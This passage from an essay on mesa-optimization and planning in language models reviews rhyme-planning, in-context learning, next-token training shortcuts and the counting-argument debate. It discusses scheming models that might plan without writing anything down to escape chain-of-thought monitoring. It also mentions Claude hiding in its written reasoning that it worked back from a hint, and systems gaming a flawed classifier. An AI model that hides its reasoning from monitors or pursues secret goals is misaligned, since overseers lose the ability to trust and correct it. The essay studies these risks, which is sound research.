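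The couplets don't show a mismatch with the base objective, because rhyming poems in the training text end in rhymes, so writing towards a rhyme improves prediction. To look for a mismatch, researchers could use prompts in which a rhyme would be a bad prediction, such as the opening of a poem by someone who never rhymes. If the model still prepared a rhyme, that preparation would no longer serve the base objective, though a simple failure to recognise the poet's style would produce the same result.

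The findings also don't show a lasting objective. The plan for "rabbit" concerns one word and matters for only one line of a poem. To show a lasting objective, researchers would need to find a representation that is active while the model writes poems, code and advice, and show that it steers all of them towards the same result. A Sokoban-playing network does keep connecting boxes to targets from one level to the next, but doing so has no meaning outside the game.

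The results on chains of facts and star graphs suggest limits only on what a model can do in one forward pass. A system that writes thousands of tokens runs thousands of passes, so we can infer little from these limits about what it can achieve overall.

### Regression as mesa-optimization

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for something that involves no plan or action. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers that have to learn a rule from examples in the prompt. For instance, given pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = Φx, the network has to predict y for a new x while its weights stay fixed.

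One way to find Φ is gradient descent, the method that trains the network itself. It starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it in proportion to the errors on the examples:

Φ<sub>new</sub> = Φ − η Σ<sub>i</sub> (Φx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>

Here η sets the size of the correction. For example, if η is 0.1 and the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, the guess for Φ goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2.

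A transformer can perform these steps with attention. After one step from 0, the prediction for a new x is η Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>x), a sum of the earlier answers weighted by how well their inputs match the new one. A simplified attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum, so it can carry out one step. The researchers report compelling evidence that trained transformers use this construction.

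In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues extend the idea to predicting a sequence. They hypothesize that as the network processes a sequence, it builds a small model of that particular sequence, improves the model by gradient descent within the forward pass, and uses it to predict what comes next. They call this process mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

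There is a good case for calling a network a mesa-optimizer if it runs a learning algorithm internally. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights for ones that score well. But their definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* describes the network's inner loss as implicit.

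Even if the term "mesa-optimizer" fits, most of the argument about risk does not apply. The inner objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which also makes the prediction accurate. This objective changes with every prompt and does not concern the world outside it. One can therefore accept that transformers are mesa-optimizers in this sense without concluding that they have goals of their own.

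### Scale and the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen connect the rhyme findings to the risk of *scheming*, where a model works towards secret goals. They note that earlier researchers induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their chains of thought. A model that could plan without writing anything down might escape this kind of monitoring.

Researchers found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. But planning improved with size, which concerns them, and they recommend monitoring it as models grow. The improvement was clear for choosing between "a" and "an", but only slight for preparing whole lines of verse. Rhyme experiments on other open models also suggest that size isn't the only factor. Scheming would also require a secret goal, which better planning does not give a model.

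If a model did have such a goal, current tools might miss it. An attribution graph usually explains a single output token, but a hidden goal might influence many choices without producing a token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from broader actions instead, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion. To do this, researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action.

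The way a model learns may matter as much as its size. Ordinary training always gives the model the correct earlier tokens, which is called *teacher forcing*. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that this can prevent a model from learning to plan. They use star-shaped graphs like those Xu and colleagues later used, but their model has to write the whole path from the centre to the target.

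Suppose the branches are 1 → 5 → 8 → 2 and 1 → 9 → 4 → 7, and the target is 7. The correct path is 1, 9, 4, 7. When the model predicts 4 during training, its input already includes the 9, so it only needs to look up which node follows 9. It can predict 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues.

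Only the choice of node 9 requires the model to find out which branch leads to the target. The model can predict the later nodes with the shortcut, so it no longer learns anything about planning from them, and choosing 9 becomes almost impossible to learn. When the model later writes a path by itself, it picks a branch at random and follows it correctly to the end. With two branches, it is right half the time, which is the accuracy *The Factorization Curse* (2024) gives for this failure.

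To test the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to produce the path without seeing its correct earlier nodes. These models could learn the first node, which supports the idea that the shortcut was the obstacle, although *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that the method did not work consistently. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that removing the shortcut isn't enough. Their models had to name only the first node, so they had no correct path to copy from, yet a small transformer trained from scratch managed only three steps.

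A model that learns from its own output can't rely on correct earlier tokens. If it picks the wrong branch, the rest of the path is wrong too, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as a cascade of errors. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that reinforcement learning may favor planning more strongly.

The Sokoban network is consistent with this idea. It learned from the results of its own moves, and it comes closest to search. But it also has a memory shaped like the board and a task where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so its training method may not be the reason. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could take two copies of one language model, continue next-token training on one, and reward the other for complete couplets it writes. They could then check which copy represents the ending earlier and prepares more of the line for it.

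If Hanna and Ameisen are right, evidence from models trained mainly to predict text could lead researchers to underestimate planning in models with extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also rewards results rather than agreement with an existing text, so a model could learn a substitute goal that earns the same reward.

### Goals without search

Demski doubts that search is the right thing to look for. In 2020, he applied his distinction between selection and control to trained networks, contrasting *mesa-search* with *mesa-control*. A mesa-controller moves towards a goal at every step without comparing candidates, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm. Demski accepts that systems that search may be the most worrying, because they could model the world and their own training and plan around both. But a definition limited to search could lead researchers to solve the problem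 in theory while systems without search still caused it in practice. For example, a table of all the answers a search would find could produce the same behaviour without searching.

The discussion began with a network trained by reinforcement learning on games that resemble a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Even with its weights fixed after training, the network improved within each new game, trying different machines before settling on the best. Demski saw this as a learned learning algorithm and considered it more concerning than a thermostat. Critics replied that a simple rule could produce the same behaviour, and that any good policy has to respond to what it observes.

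One participant in the discussion thread *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* would not normally call the network's updating "search", but questioned whether the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control means much. They were concerned that restrictions on the original training process may not apply to the processes it produces.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, according to a reader's account in a discussion of Belrose and Pope's work. Its behaviour shows a mismatch between what it was trained to do and what it learned, but doesn't show whether it searches by comparing plans.

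If a system can pursue the wrong goal through control alone, failing to find search in a language model is not very reassuring. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this by saying it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient, though they assume that it gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective.

Search still affects how well a system pursues its goal in unfamiliar situations. Stored predictions can fail when the layout changes, as in the two-door example. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about systems that remain competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong objective. A controller with flexible enough responses might also do this, but a fixed set of rules is more likely to fail in obvious ways.

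### Whether networks contain goals

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) mainly criticizes a *counting argument* that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines. According to this argument, many different goals could lead a model to scheme and still do well in training, while only a few specific goals would make it do well honestly. Training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope question whether networks have goals in the sense this argument requires.

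Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, networks would never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. An astronomical number of functions solve those problems but get most others wrong, and far fewer solve them all. Yet such networks learn to solve new problems. We therefore can't work out how likely training is to produce each outcome just by counting the possible outcomes.

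They also reject *goal realism*, the idea that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that replacing the goal would redirect the whole system. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the network has to retain information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case it is relevant to another.

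The rhyme findings count against the most sweeping version of this view. When researchers injected "green", Claude wrote towards it, so the model has something like a slot for its target, at least over one line. This is compatible with Millidge's point, though. Every poem needs a different ending, so storing the ending separately is useful. Storing a goal in replaceable form would be much less useful if the goal stayed the same throughout training. The Sokoban network's goal never changed, and it seems to be built into the network's kernels.

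If lasting goals generally end up in the weights like this, the findings about planned words will not help researchers find them. A system could then also pursue a goal consistently without the explicit representation that Hubinger and colleagues require.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a network had an inner objective, that objective might not determine its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As the number of proposals grows, they expect the system to find plans that exploit weaknesses in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the room constantly and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

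The hospital example is a good reason not to infer scheming just because a network contains an inner search. The winning moves that Leela's last layers discard also support this caution. But a hospital system that never operates on patients has still failed badly. More search made it better at satisfying a poor substitute for good care, which is close to the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The example is therefore a stronger argument against inferring scheming than against their broader claim.

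In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes defends counting arguments. He argues that a sensible count already favours simple functions, because they leave more of the network's description free to vary, so more versions of the network implement them. With this count, the argument does not predict that networks fail to generalize, but he thinks it still favours misaligned goals in a powerful system, since a schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers during training.

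Another commenter asks what counting adds if the argument rests on simplicity, and points again to the coin game, where moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the network's behaviour. Byrnes replies that a scheming model would also behave well in those levels, but he considers scheming far beyond the networks in the coin game.

Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback. Anyone who agrees that counting possibilities is no guide to their probability can reject the counting argument, whatever they think about goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* took up the disagreement again in May 2026. The experiments on rhymes and chains of facts can't settle it, because they only examine targets that the prompt supplies, while the disagreement is about which lasting goals training tends to produce.

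### Search that the model writes down

A language model can also search in its written reasoning, which means it can pursue a goal without a hidden search. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that hard problems require this kind of exploration. Textbooks present finished solutions but leave out most of the failed attempts that led to them. Xiang and colleagues describe the full process as

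q → z<sub>1</sub> → … → z<sub>K</sub> → (s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>, a)

Here q is the question, the z's are the exploratory thoughts, the s's are the steps of the final solution, and a is the answer. The example is a geometry problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes only a few sentences, but just a handful of more than 600 participants found it. The opening step makes little sense to someone who doesn't yet know how the proof will end, so the solution is hard to find by writing it from start to finish.

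They propose training models to write out the exploration too, using both reinforcement learning and records of search algorithms converted to text. They also argue that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, already behave in ways consistent with searching in text. On a set of competition problems, o1's lead over most other models grew as the problems got harder.

A model that writes out its reasoning can search over many forward passes, proposing several approaches and dropping those that fail, as small transformers do when they explore a graph by writing down the nodes they have visited. If models do most of their planning this way, people can read the plans, and the short-range preparation found when models write couplets matters less for safety.

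But a model's written reasoning may not show everything that determines its answer. In the cosine problem, for example, Claude worked backwards from the hint, and its written steps concealed this. Even when the written reasoning is accurate, the model uses hidden computation to come up with each approach and judge when to abandon it. A bias in those judgments could steer a search that looks reasonable in writing. A search can also serve the wrong objective whether it is written or hidden.

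Researchers can test whether a model's written comparison of approaches affects its choice by editing the comparison. They could change the verdict on an approach the model rejected, let the model continue from there, and see whether it now chooses that approach. If the choice stays the same however they edit the verdict, something other than the written comparison is determining the choice, and they would have to look for the cause in the activations.
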